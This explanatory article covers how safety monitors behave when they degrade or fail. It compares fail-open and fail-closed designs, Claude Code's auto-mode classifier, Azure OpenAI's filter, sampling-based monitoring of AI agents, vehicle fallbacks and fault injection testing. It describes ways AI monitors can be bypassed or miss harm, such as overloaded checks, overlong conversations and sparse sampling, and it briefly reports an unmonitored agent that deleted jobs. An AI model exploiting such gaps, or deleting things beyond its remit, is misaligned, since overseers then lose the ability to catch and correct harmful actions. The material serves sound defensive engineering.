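A monitor sometimes returns no verdict because it times out, crashes or receives more requests than it can handle. When that happens, the software around it lets the unchecked action proceed in a fail-open system and blocks it in a fail-closed one.

Suppose a software agent built on a language model proposes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones when it responds. Without outages, one harmful action gets through. If the monitor gives no verdict on a random 1% of actions, a fail-open system lets through about two harmful actions, and at 10% it lets through about 11. A fail-closed system lets through about one at most, but missing verdicts cause it to block 10,000 actions at 1% and 100,000 at 10%.

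Programmers can make this choice without realising it. If a library reports that a check has crashed, and the program logs the error and carries on, the program fails open.

### When blocking is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an unchecked action is harmful, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of blocking it. Letting the action proceed costs p × H on average, so the software should block it when

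p × H > C

The monitor's accuracy does not matter here, because the monitor has given no verdict. C, the cost of blocking an action, includes lost time and any harm from not acting. In the table, C is $5 for every action.

| Proposed action | Chance that it is harmful | Harm | Average harm if unchecked | Average harm if ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $0.01 | $0.10 |
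| Edit a file that has a backup | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $0.10 | $1 |
| Update a live website | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $2 | $20 |
| Delete a customer database | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

With the ordinary probabilities, the software should block only the deletion. If harmful actions are ten times as likely during an outage, it should also block the website update. The designers only need to know whether p is above or below a threshold, which for the website is 5/20,000, or 1 in 4,000.

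A tenfold increase is plausible if harmful actions are more likely to go without a verdict. By Bayes' rule,

P(harmful | no verdict) = P(harmful) × P(no verdict | harmful) / P(no verdict)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 website updates is harmful, and the check fails to answer for 10% of harmful updates and 1% of harmless ones. An update without a verdict then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

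Some real failures depend on what the agent has been doing. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. According to Anthropic, the classifier can fail because the conversation is too long, or because a separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. An attacker might also overload a check. Engineers can find out whether outages coincide with danger by later running the check on the actions it missed and comparing the share of harmful ones with the usual share.

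The cost of blocking can also change during an outage. Delaying a website update for ten minutes may cost $5, but delaying a repair to a broken payment page all day may cost hundreds of dollars. The rule uses average harm, so a company that could not survive a $1,000,000 loss should be more cautious than the rule implies.

### Retries, simpler checks and reversible actions

Retrying is often the easiest way to handle a brief fault. If a check fails to answer 1% of the time and the failures are independent, three attempts leave only one action in a million without a verdict. Resending the same action until one verdict arrives also avoids the increase in error rate that comes from letting a policy propose new actions after each rejection.

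Retries don't help while the check is completely down, and they can make an overload worse. If every program immediately resent each failed request ten times, the check could receive up to 11 times its normal traffic. Programs therefore usually wait longer after each failure. With a first pause of one second that doubles each time, ten retries take about 17 minutes, which is acceptable for a file edit but too long for a moving machine.

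A simpler backup check can be better than letting everything through or blocking everything. Suppose the backup misses 20% of harmful website updates and blocks 10% of harmless ones. With the ordinary probability of harm, its average cost per update is 20% × $2 + 10% × $5 = $0.90, compared with $2 for letting every update through and $5 for blocking every update. When harm is ten times as likely, the backup costs $4.50 per update, still less than the $5 for blocking everything. At that higher risk, blocking everything would be cheaper if the backup missed more than 22.5% of harmful updates.

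The backup should also make different mistakes from the policy. Anthropic explains that Claude Code generally uses the session's own model as the classifier if the default classifier model is unavailable from the provider or an organisation's rules exclude it. The same model then proposes and reviews the actions, so it may overlook its own errors.

Another option is to allow only actions that do no lasting damage. In auto mode, an agent can read files and search text without the classifier's approval, because neither action can modify anything. Most edits in the project's own folder also skip the classifier. The agent can therefore continue part of its work during an outage. But whether an action does lasting damage depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file does if no copy exists, and reading a confidential file can if the agent is then able to send its contents elsewhere.

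The software can also ask a person, who may be able to judge an action that the automatic check could not. This works for occasional failures, but during a long outage the reviewers' queue can grow rapidly. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask.

### What Azure OpenAI and Claude Code do

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft cloud service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models. Its content filter checks users' prompts and the models' answers for categories such as violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as it stood on 26 April 2026, states that if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", so the service fails open.

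When the filter fails, the response still has status code 200, the standard web code for success, and the field that gives the reason the answer ended looks normal. The only sign of the failure is an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. An application that checks only the status code will show users the unfiltered answer as if the filter had approved it.

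An application that checks for the error can still miss it by looking for the wrong field name. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an October 2024 version of the documentation, describes the same fail-open behaviour but puts the error in a field called "content_filter_result", whereas the 2026 version calls the field "content_filter_results". It would be safer to show an answer only if the response contains a result for every required category, which the service can supply as annotations. The application would then fail closed even though the filter fails open, but it would have to wait for those results before displaying any text.

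Claude Code mostly fails closed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026, so how auto mode behaves during outages affects many users. The table summarises Anthropic's documentation as of 24 and 28 November 2026. The server in the table can review actions in place of Claude Code's own classifier requests.

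| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| The server does not review the session at all | Claude Code sends its own classifier requests |
| The server gives no verdict on an action | Claude Code denies the action and can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict |
| Claude Code's own classifier is temporarily unavailable | The action does not run, and the agent can retry it or continue with read-only tasks |
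| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier, and Claude Code cannot shorten it | In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user; in an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action does not run |

Claude Code also denies an action if other software changes it after the server reviews it, because the verdict applied to the original version. For instance, approval to delete one folder should not carry over to a command that now deletes its parent folder.

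Failing closed can let a small fault block every checked action. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed a check until the token was renewed. Claude Code now renews the token and retries the request once. Before version 2.1.280, when the server returned no verdicts, Claude Code also kept denying actions without stopping the turn, so an agent could keep making futile attempts.

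A denial should make clear whether the check judged the action dangerous or returned no verdict. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code then asks the user to approve actions. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code also counted cases where a separate safety filter had rejected the classifier's request toward these limits, and it sent the agent the same message as for a block. It now tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe and that it should continue with other tasks. Keeping the two kinds of denial separate also prevents an outage from looking like a rise in dangerous behaviour.

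The difference between the two products fits the cost rule. An unfiltered answer often does little harm, while blocking every answer would stop all the applications that use the service. A coding agent can delete files or change a live system, so a mistake can do far more harm than a short wait. Microsoft does not give this as its reason, though, and the same reasoning would not justify failing open in an application that automatically runs commands from the model's answers.

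None of these responses helps if the software never requests a verdict. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Software can guard against such gaps by releasing only output that has proof of approval, rather than all output that no check has rejected.

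### Checks that hold an action and checks that review it later

All the checks in the cost calculation are blocking checks, which hold an action until they finish. They can prevent harm completely, but they delay every action they examine, and an outage forces a choice between risking harm and losing service. An after-the-fact check examines a record of the action after it runs. It causes no delay, and its failure does not stop the agent, but it can only limit harm that is ongoing or reversible.

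Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the two kinds separately when it explains how the company monitors its own use of AI. The blocking measures include classifiers, reviews of code changes and sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. The report also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. This distinction matters because a reviewer who discovers the next day that an agent deleted a file may be able to restore it from a backup, but cannot recall a secret that the agent sent to a stranger.

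The harm from a slow after-the-fact check depends on how quickly damage accumulates. If a faulty agent deletes ten files an hour, a review after one hour finds ten missing files, and a review after a day finds 240. An outage adds to this delay. Suppose a monitor can review 1,200 records an hour and receives 1,000. A three-hour outage leaves a backlog of 3,000 records, and the monitor needs 15 hours to clear it with its spare capacity of 200 an hour. If the system discards the waiting records instead of storing them, nobody will ever review those actions.

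Many after-the-fact monitors examine only a sample of the records. If a monitor examines a random share s of them, its chance of examining at least one of n harmful records is

1 − (1 − s)^n

The table assumes that the monitor recognises every harmful record it examines.

| Share examined | Chance of catching a single incident | Incidents before the chance of catching at least one reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
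| 10% | 10% | 29 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

A commentary on the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the lower two rates, 0.2% and 0.02%, as the sampling rates for some of the traffic that Anthropic monitored after the fact. Each week, people manually reviewed about 50 records of agents' work. Sampling at these rates can reveal frequent bad behavior but will almost certainly miss a single catastrophic action. The commentary also mentions an unmonitored agent that deleted jobs, which people noticed only because of the damage.

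Some systems combine the two kinds of check. When Claude Code's main agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, and the subagent's actions go through the same approval process as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If the classifier is unavailable for this last review, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Withholding the report would not undo the subagent's actions, but a misleading report could influence what the main agent does next, so this design relies on the main agent to follow the note.

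### What METR could establish about Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders can read how a product should behave during an outage, but they have a much harder time judging how well a developer monitors its own internal agents. METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's report about misalignment, meaning AI models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

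Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agree with that rating in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). Their agreement rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

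The reviewers had access to the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

But Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on that internal document and describe it as "relatively lightweight". A written report can reveal gaps that the developer knows about and chooses to describe. A reviewer would need logs or access to the running system to measure how many dangerous actions the monitors miss, or to switch off a classifier and see whether the agents stop.

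Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the company has extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These changes address gaps in coverage, but an outside evaluator would still have to test how quickly the monitoring detects a dangerous action and what happens when the monitoring fails.

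## Choosing a fallback for a machine in motion

Withholding a software agent's next command leaves everything as it was, but a moving machine has no such neutral state. When the motors are switched off, the delivery vehicle keeps rolling at nearly 10 m/s, a drone falls, and a two-legged robot topples over. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A robot arm can lock its joints, as the arm in Cao and colleagues' experiment did, but locking them is the wrong response if the arm has just pinned someone's hand.

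*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, treats a safe stop as a form of recovery with its own goal, not just a way to suppress the current action. It recommends that developers report where the machine may stop, how much control it still has, how much delay it can tolerate and which sensors the stop depends on.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the goal of such a manoeuvre is called the minimal risk condition. The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. A trip might end early because the driving system fails, the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, or a human driver ignores a request to take over.

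The engineering body SAE International uses the same term in its standard J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation. An older wording, cited in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), mentioned only a "condition" that reduces the risk of a crash and did not say the vehicle had to stop. SAE International last revised the standard in April 2021, as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), which still calls the term ambiguous, the condition is now basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) has since classified the ways in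 which a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

The best way to stop depends on the fault and the surroundings. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

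A proposed UN amendment from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The weaker word "mitigated" seems right, because a stop can reduce the risk without being the safest possible action.

### Five responses to a degraded monitor

If engineers or the vehicle's software detects that a monitor has degraded, the vehicle may not need to stop. The table compares five responses.

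| Response | Faults it suits | Cost | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger safety margins | Noise or delay with a known limit | More needless braking | The estimate of how large the error can be |
| Lower speed | Shorter sensor range, slower verdicts | Longer trips | Brakes and short-range detection |
| Smaller operating area | Faults that matter only in some conditions, such as darkness | Lost routes or working hours | Positioning, and a safe way back into the area |
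| Handover to a person | Situations that develop slowly and that the software cannot interpret | Staff and waiting time | The link to the person, and safe control until they take over |
| Controlled stop | Loss of the monitor, or a fault nobody understands | The end of the trip, and possibly a blocked road | Brakes, somewhere safe to stop and often steering |

Suppose dirt on the lens reduces the distance at which the delivery vehicle detects pedestrians to 10 m. Slowing down helps, but a larger margin doesn't, because the vehicle cannot brake for someone it has not detected. At 7.8 m/s, the vehicle covers 3.9 m during its reaction time of 0.5 seconds and 6.1 m while braking, so it can just stop in time. Trips take about 28% longer. If the range shrinks to 5 m, the highest safe speed is 5 m/s and trips take twice as long. Service therefore declines gradually without making the vehicle less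 safe, provided that the vehicle has an accurate estimate of its detection range.

When one condition causes most of the danger, a smaller operating area that excludes it can prevent most dangerous errors with little loss of driving time. In the earlier example, staying out of fog would give up 2% of driving time and avoid 60 of the 68 dangerous errors that the monitor missed. A vehicle already in fog needs another response until it gets out.

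Handing control to a person is a slow fallback. If the person needs eight seconds to understand the situation, a vehicle at 10 m/s travels 80 m in that time. The vehicle has to stay safe on its own for that long, and it needs another fallback in case nobody responds.

A controlled stop can also endanger others or block the road, as driverless taxis did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. Pulling over usually leaves the vehicle in a better place, but it also requires steering and a reliable view of the roadside. The case for stopping in the lane therefore gets stronger as a vehicle loses more of its sensors.

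### Keeping the fallback possible

*RISK* (2026), which studies industrial control systems, describes two ways a recovery can fail. A recovery is infeasible if the system breaks the limit the recovery was meant to protect, or does not reach a safe state in time. It is unsafe if it breaks a different limit on the way. For example, when the delivery vehicle swerves to avoid a pedestrian, the recovery is infeasible if the vehicle hits the pedestrian anyway, and unsafe if it hits a cyclist instead.

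*RESCUE* points out that whether a machine can recover depends on which recovery actions are available and how much time is left, as well as on its position and speed. A vehicle that could steer around an obstacle may be unable to avoid it with brakes alone, so a steering fault can make a collision unavoidable in a situation that was previously safe.

For this reason, some controllers check that a fallback exists before they carry out each command, as the fallback-safe controller in the taxiing experiment does with its stored plan. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) describes a planner that generates many possible sequences of commands, accepts those that leave a feasible fallback, and averages them. The average needs its own check because, if half of the accepted sequences pass a pole on the left and half on the right, their average may lead straight into the pole. If the averaged command fails the check,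 the planner tries the first command of the best accepted sequence.

Once recovery begins, the time allowed for it counts down and does not restart at each update. If it did restart, a controller could stay three seconds from safety indefinitely.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) gives a robot more freedom by letting the policy run as long as a switch to recovery would still work. The monitor predicts the first moment when a switch of a given duration would no longer return the robot to a "tube" around its planned path.

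Predictions like these start from an estimate of the machine's state, which may be wrong. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, show how to keep a fallback available despite such errors. Their method has four steps:

1. The designers choose a small backup set, in which a simple backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.
2. While the machine operates, the filter simulates what would happen over the next few seconds if the backup controller took over now.
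3. It surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path.
4. It limits the policy's actions so that the whole tube stays within the safety limits and ends inside the backup set.

If the current estimate is wrong by at most δ, a tube of the following radius is wide enough at a time τ into the simulation:

δ × e^((L_f + L_g ū)τ)

Here ū is the largest command the backup controller can give. L_f and L_g bound how quickly a small difference in state can grow, with L_f covering the machine's own motion and L_g the effect of commands. The formula covers many kinds of machine and can greatly overestimate the error. For simple motion in a straight line, the error grows more slowly. If the delivery vehicle's position is wrong by up to 0.5 m and its speed by up to 0.2 m/s, its predicted position two seconds into braking is wrong by up to 0.9 m. A fallback that takes longer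 needs either a more accurate estimate of position and speed or more room.

Measurement-robust filters can run out of acceptable actions, and the method also handles this problem. If the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, the backup controller takes over, and the theorem guarantees that it will keep the machine safe starting from any estimated state that passes the tube check.

van Wijk and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 0.1 radians per second. Its initial estimate could be wrong by up to 0.02, and the main controller deliberately tried to exceed the limit. The standard backup method, which treats the estimate as the truth, let the spacecraft rotate too fast. The new method kept it within the limit without exceeding the available torque. The simulation illustrates the theorem but says little about real hardware, because the model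 of the spacecraft was exact and the researchers assumed a bound on the estimation error.

The estimate must also remain accurate enough inside the backup set. For a machine that locates itself by camera, van Wijk and colleagues suggest a place with many visual features. Such a vehicle might plan to stop near clear landmarks rather than beside a blank wall.

As a sensor gets worse, δ grows and the tube widens. If δ grows slowly, the machine can start its fallback while the tube still fits. If δ jumps, the tube may no longer fit anywhere, in which case the guarantee is lost before the fallback starts.

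### Rapid switching near a threshold

Suppose the delivery vehicle switches to a slow mode whenever its estimated detection range drops below 15 m. It makes ten estimates a second, each with an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1 m. If the true range is exactly 15 m, each estimate is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, so the vehicle changes mode about five times a second. This wears out the brakes and confuses other drivers. In some systems, rapid switching between two controllers causes instability even though each controller is stable on its own.

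The usual fix is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving the slow mode. The vehicle still slows down when the estimated range falls below 15 m, but it speeds up again only when an estimate exceeds a higher value. The table shows the average number of mode changes for the worst case, in which the true range lies midway between the two thresholds.

| Vehicle slows below | Vehicle speeds up above | Mode changes per minute |
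|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 15 m | 300 |
| 15 m | 17 m | 95 |
| 15 m | 19 m | 14 |
| 15 m | 21 m | 0.8 |

The gap has to be several times as wide as the noise, so a gap that worked with a clean sensor may be too narrow for a degraded one. It should also lie on the safe side, because lowering the entry threshold to 9 m would reduce switching just as well but would let the vehicle drive at full speed with too little warning.

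A minimum dwell time keeps the vehicle in the slow mode for at least, say, ten seconds, which limits it to six slowdowns a minute however noisy the sensor is. The minimum should not apply to the normal mode, where it would delay a necessary slowdown. The vehicle must also be able to leave the slow mode early for a full stop.

Both fixes keep the vehicle slow for longer than necessary, and neither corrects a persistent error, such as a sensor that always overestimates its range.

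A safety filter can chatter too, even without separate modes. In van Wijk and colleagues' work, each new measurement corrected the state estimate, and the corrections made the filter's commands fluctuate at the edge of the safe set. Allowing for a larger correction than the actual one reduced the fluctuation.

### Should the first alarm end the policy's control?

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses a permanent dwell time. The policy must show at every step that it can return the system to a region where the backup controller works. If it fails to show this even once, the system follows the last stored recovery plan, and the backup controller then stays in charge for good.

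Ending the policy's control at the first alarm makes sense if one failure is good evidence that the policy is broken. It also stops a faulty policy from getting repeated chances to find an action that the monitor wrongly accepts. But under this rule, a small increase in false alarms can cause a large loss of service. If false alarms occur at random, on average once every ten hours, and each one ends the policy's control for the rest of an eight-hour shift, the policy loses 31% of its working time. At twice that rate, it loses 50%. If each false alarm caused only a 30-second pause, the losses would be about 0.1% and 0.2%.

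The rule can also remove a controller that is about to solve the problem. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) simulated a spacecraft whose learned controller identifies a failed actuator during flight and adapts to it. Within the range of faults covered in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. A conventional controller that did not account for the faults never recovered.

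A spacecraft with a reversed actuator at first turns the wrong way, which looks exactly like a controller failure. Shojaei found that a shield that takes over permanently can suppress even a capable controller. The proposed alternative gives the controller a deadline to recover, and the shield takes over only if the controller misses it. With this rule, the controller stayed "94.5% autonomous", and the shield still caught cases where the controller did not recover.

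The deadline comes from split-conformal calibration, the ranking method described earlier for alarm thresholds. For example, engineers with records of 99 successful recoveries could set the deadline at the 95th shortest recovery time, so that the shield interrupts at most 5% of similar recoveries on average.

A deadline calibrated like this limits needless takeovers but doesn't limit the harm that occurs during the wait. If the 95th shortest recovery takes 40 seconds but the fallback works only when it starts within 30, the shield has to take over by 30 seconds, even though it will interrupt more recoveries that would have succeeded. A delivery vehicle with one second to avoid a pedestrian may have no time to let the policy adapt.

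Waiting is harder to justify when the fault is unfamiliar. The spacecraft's controller recovered from faults outside the range covered in training only 57–67% of the time, even after retraining. The calibrated deadline may not suit such faults, because their recovery times can follow a different pattern.

### When the trusted and learned parts share information

A trusted monitor is often simple, which can make it overcautious. One design, Perception Simplex, adds a geometric lidar detector to a learned driving system. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and it stops the car if the learned system has missed an obstacle that matters. But it has no information about where the lanes are, so it also stops the car for some obstacles beside the car's path.

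*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor and the learned planner exchange information. When the monitor rejects an action, it sends the planner the constraint that the action broke, and the planner can propose another. This feedback does not weaken the monitor, because the car carries out the new action only if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes.

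The monitor in turn uses the learned system's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

The researchers tested the lane information in the CARLA simulator, on roads without traffic. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each of two situations.

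| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane information | None | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both monitored designs came to a full stop, which ended the run before the car finished the route. In a separate test of the messages from monitor to planner, run in the nuPlan simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes by changing lanes early enough. The researchers did not test messages in both directions in one system.

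Bansal and colleagues prove that the lane information preserves the original guarantee if the obstacle detector is the only learned part that fails. The monitor may use only information that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it, because one error in an earlier processing stage could mislead both the detector and its monitor.

The exchange weakens protection when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose the learned system misses an obstacle in the car's lane and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the obstacle seems to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but the new monitor would only release the throttle.

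Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes a dangerous failure directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. If both learned functions have failed, the probabilities of a dangerous failure are:

- Perception Simplex: f₁
- monitor with lane information: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃
- learned system alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

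Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on f₃. With f₁ = 20%, f₂ = 90% and f₃ = 50%, the three probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%. If every lane error misleads the monitor, the monitor provides no protection in this situation.

How often both functions fail together matters just as much. The proof requires only that neither function uses the other's output. In the experiment, both belonged to the same learned driving model and used the same camera and lidar data, so glare or snow could affect both. The tests assumed correct lane detection and working sensors, so they did not measure this risk. The monitor no longer fits Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a simple, possibly perfect channel, because it now relies on a learned component. A designer who wants both the guarantee and the smoother driving could take lane positions from a separate source, such as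 a verified map.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to reach a minimal risk condition by moving out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view, but the software did not track her.

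In *RISK*'s terms, the recovery was unsafe because it caused a new harm on the way to its goal. Pulling over was a reasonable response to the situation the software had inferred, but not to the real one. The component that chooses a fallback can therefore fail like any other monitor, and choosing is difficult after a collision because a person may be too close for the sensors to see properly. Staying still requires much less information and is usually the better default then, although it can be dangerous on a fast road or if the car is on fire. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

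Safety statistics can miss less serious failures of this kind if they count every completed fallback as a success. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules in the draft UN regulation, notes that the draft does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur during the manoeuvre. A near miss while pulling over might therefore go unnoticed, although an injury would probably become known anyway.

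## Testing by fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults into a system to see how it responds. Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023) write in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* that the functional-safety standards ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both recommend it. They add that injecting every possible fault is impractical, so testers have to choose which ones to inject.

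To learn what happens when a monitor degrades, testers have to put faults into the monitor itself. Many published tests put faults only into the policy or the vehicle, so they show how well a working monitor handles those faults. This gives only the first point of the degradation curve, where the severity of the monitor fault is zero.

### A procedure for testing a monitor

1. State the safety claim. For the delivery vehicle, it might be that when the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian, the vehicle hits the person in fewer than 0.1% of cases, provided that the monitor is at most 100 milliseconds slower than normal.
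2. List the ways in which the monitor can degrade.
3. Choose where to inject each fault: into the monitor's inputs, its computation, its alarm, or the switch that hands control to the fallback.
4. Vary the severity of each fault and the moment when it starts.
5. Record harm and service in every run, using the measures described earlier.
6. Wherever harm rises sharply between two severities, test more severities between them.

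The table gives a basic fault list for the delivery vehicle.

| Fault | How to inject it | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add a new random error to each distance reading | Standard deviation in metres |
| Bias | Add the same error to every reading | Metres |
| Frozen values | Keep repeating an old reading | Seconds |
| Delay | Hold back the readings or the alarm | Milliseconds |
| Lost messages | Delete some of the alarms on their way to the switch | Share lost, and most lost in a row |
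| Shifted threshold | Reduce the distance at which the monitor triggers the brakes | Metres |
| Missing coverage | Hide pedestrians in part of the monitor's field of view | Degrees |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also lists alert overload among the ways monitors fail. A tester can simulate it by triggering many false alarms shortly before a real one.

The injection point determines what a test can reveal. Delaying the camera images makes the monitor evaluate an old scene, while delaying the alarm makes the brakes respond late even though the monitor evaluated the current scene correctly. A frozen reading injected after the software's plausibility check skips that check, so the result may look worse than it would on the road. If the switch sticks in the position that passes on the policy's commands, even a perfect alarm has no effect.

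The timing of a fault matters just as much. A monitor can freeze for a second on an empty road without consequences. But suppose it freezes as a pedestrian steps out 16 m ahead and the policy doesn't react. The monitor normally reacts in 0.5 seconds, which would have been fast enough to stop the vehicle in time. The freeze delays braking by another second, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 9.5 m/s.

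Testers also need a precise record of each fault. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it should lead to. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, uses a similar format. One of its faults delays a tool's response by about 15 seconds. The injector keeps a separate log of every fault that takes effect, and the fault detector under test has no access to this log. Without such a log, a tester cannot tell whether the system withstood a fault or the fault never took effect.

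Some runs should have the injector installed but set to zero severity, because the injector itself may change how the system behaves.

### Faults in pairs, and in the policy and monitor together

If the policy drives well, a faulty monitor may cause no harm during testing because there are no dangerous errors for it to catch. A policy that makes a dangerous error once per 100 hours needs the monitor only about ten times in 1,000 hours of driving. To test the monitor in a reasonable time, testers have to make the policy fail too.

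Suppose a pedestrian steps out 16 m ahead, and the policy and the monitor each normally start braking within 0.5 seconds. The vehicle can stop in time if braking starts within 0.6 seconds.

| Injected fault | Result |
|---|---|
| The policy overlooks the pedestrian | The monitor stops the vehicle in time |
| The monitor reacts 0.2 seconds late | The policy stops the vehicle in time |
| Both | The vehicle hits the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s |

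Tests of either fault alone would find nothing wrong.

A single cause can also affect both the AI system and its monitor. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) attacked a car's perception and measured how many accidents the car's safety functions prevented. Automatic emergency braking prevented only about 19% of accidents when it used the same compromised data. The study recommends giving it an independent sensor or a data stream that can withstand faults. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) injected faults only into the software that controls insulin doses, so its results do not cover bad sensor data, which it acknowledges could affect both the controller and the monitor.

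Faults within the monitor can also combine. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance program that estimates the distance to the car ahead from both camera and radar. False camera distances alone caused no hazard, because the radar data was still correct. False data from both sensors sometimes caused hazards, but mainly because of the radar. A tester therefore has to inject each fault alone as well as both together to tell whether the combination matters.

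Testing the seven faults in the list one at a time, at ten severities each, takes 70 settings. Testing them in pairs takes 2,100, because the faults form 21 pairs and each pair has 100 combinations of severities.

### DriveFI and guided search

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) introduce DriveFI, a tool that searches for dangerous faults instead of picking them at random. They tested two driving systems in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within 1 m of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

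Researchers first injected about 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a hazard. Driving software recalculates its commands many times a second and smooths out sudden changes, so a brief error usually disappears before it affects the car. Most driving situations also leave some margin for error.

For the guided search, the researchers used Apollo and 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting a detected obstacle. Each fault could strike in any of the 2,400 camera frames of a driving scenario, which gives 98,400 possibilities. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days for one scenario. DriveFI narrows them down as follows:

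1. It runs the scenario without faults and records the software's variables and the car's motion.
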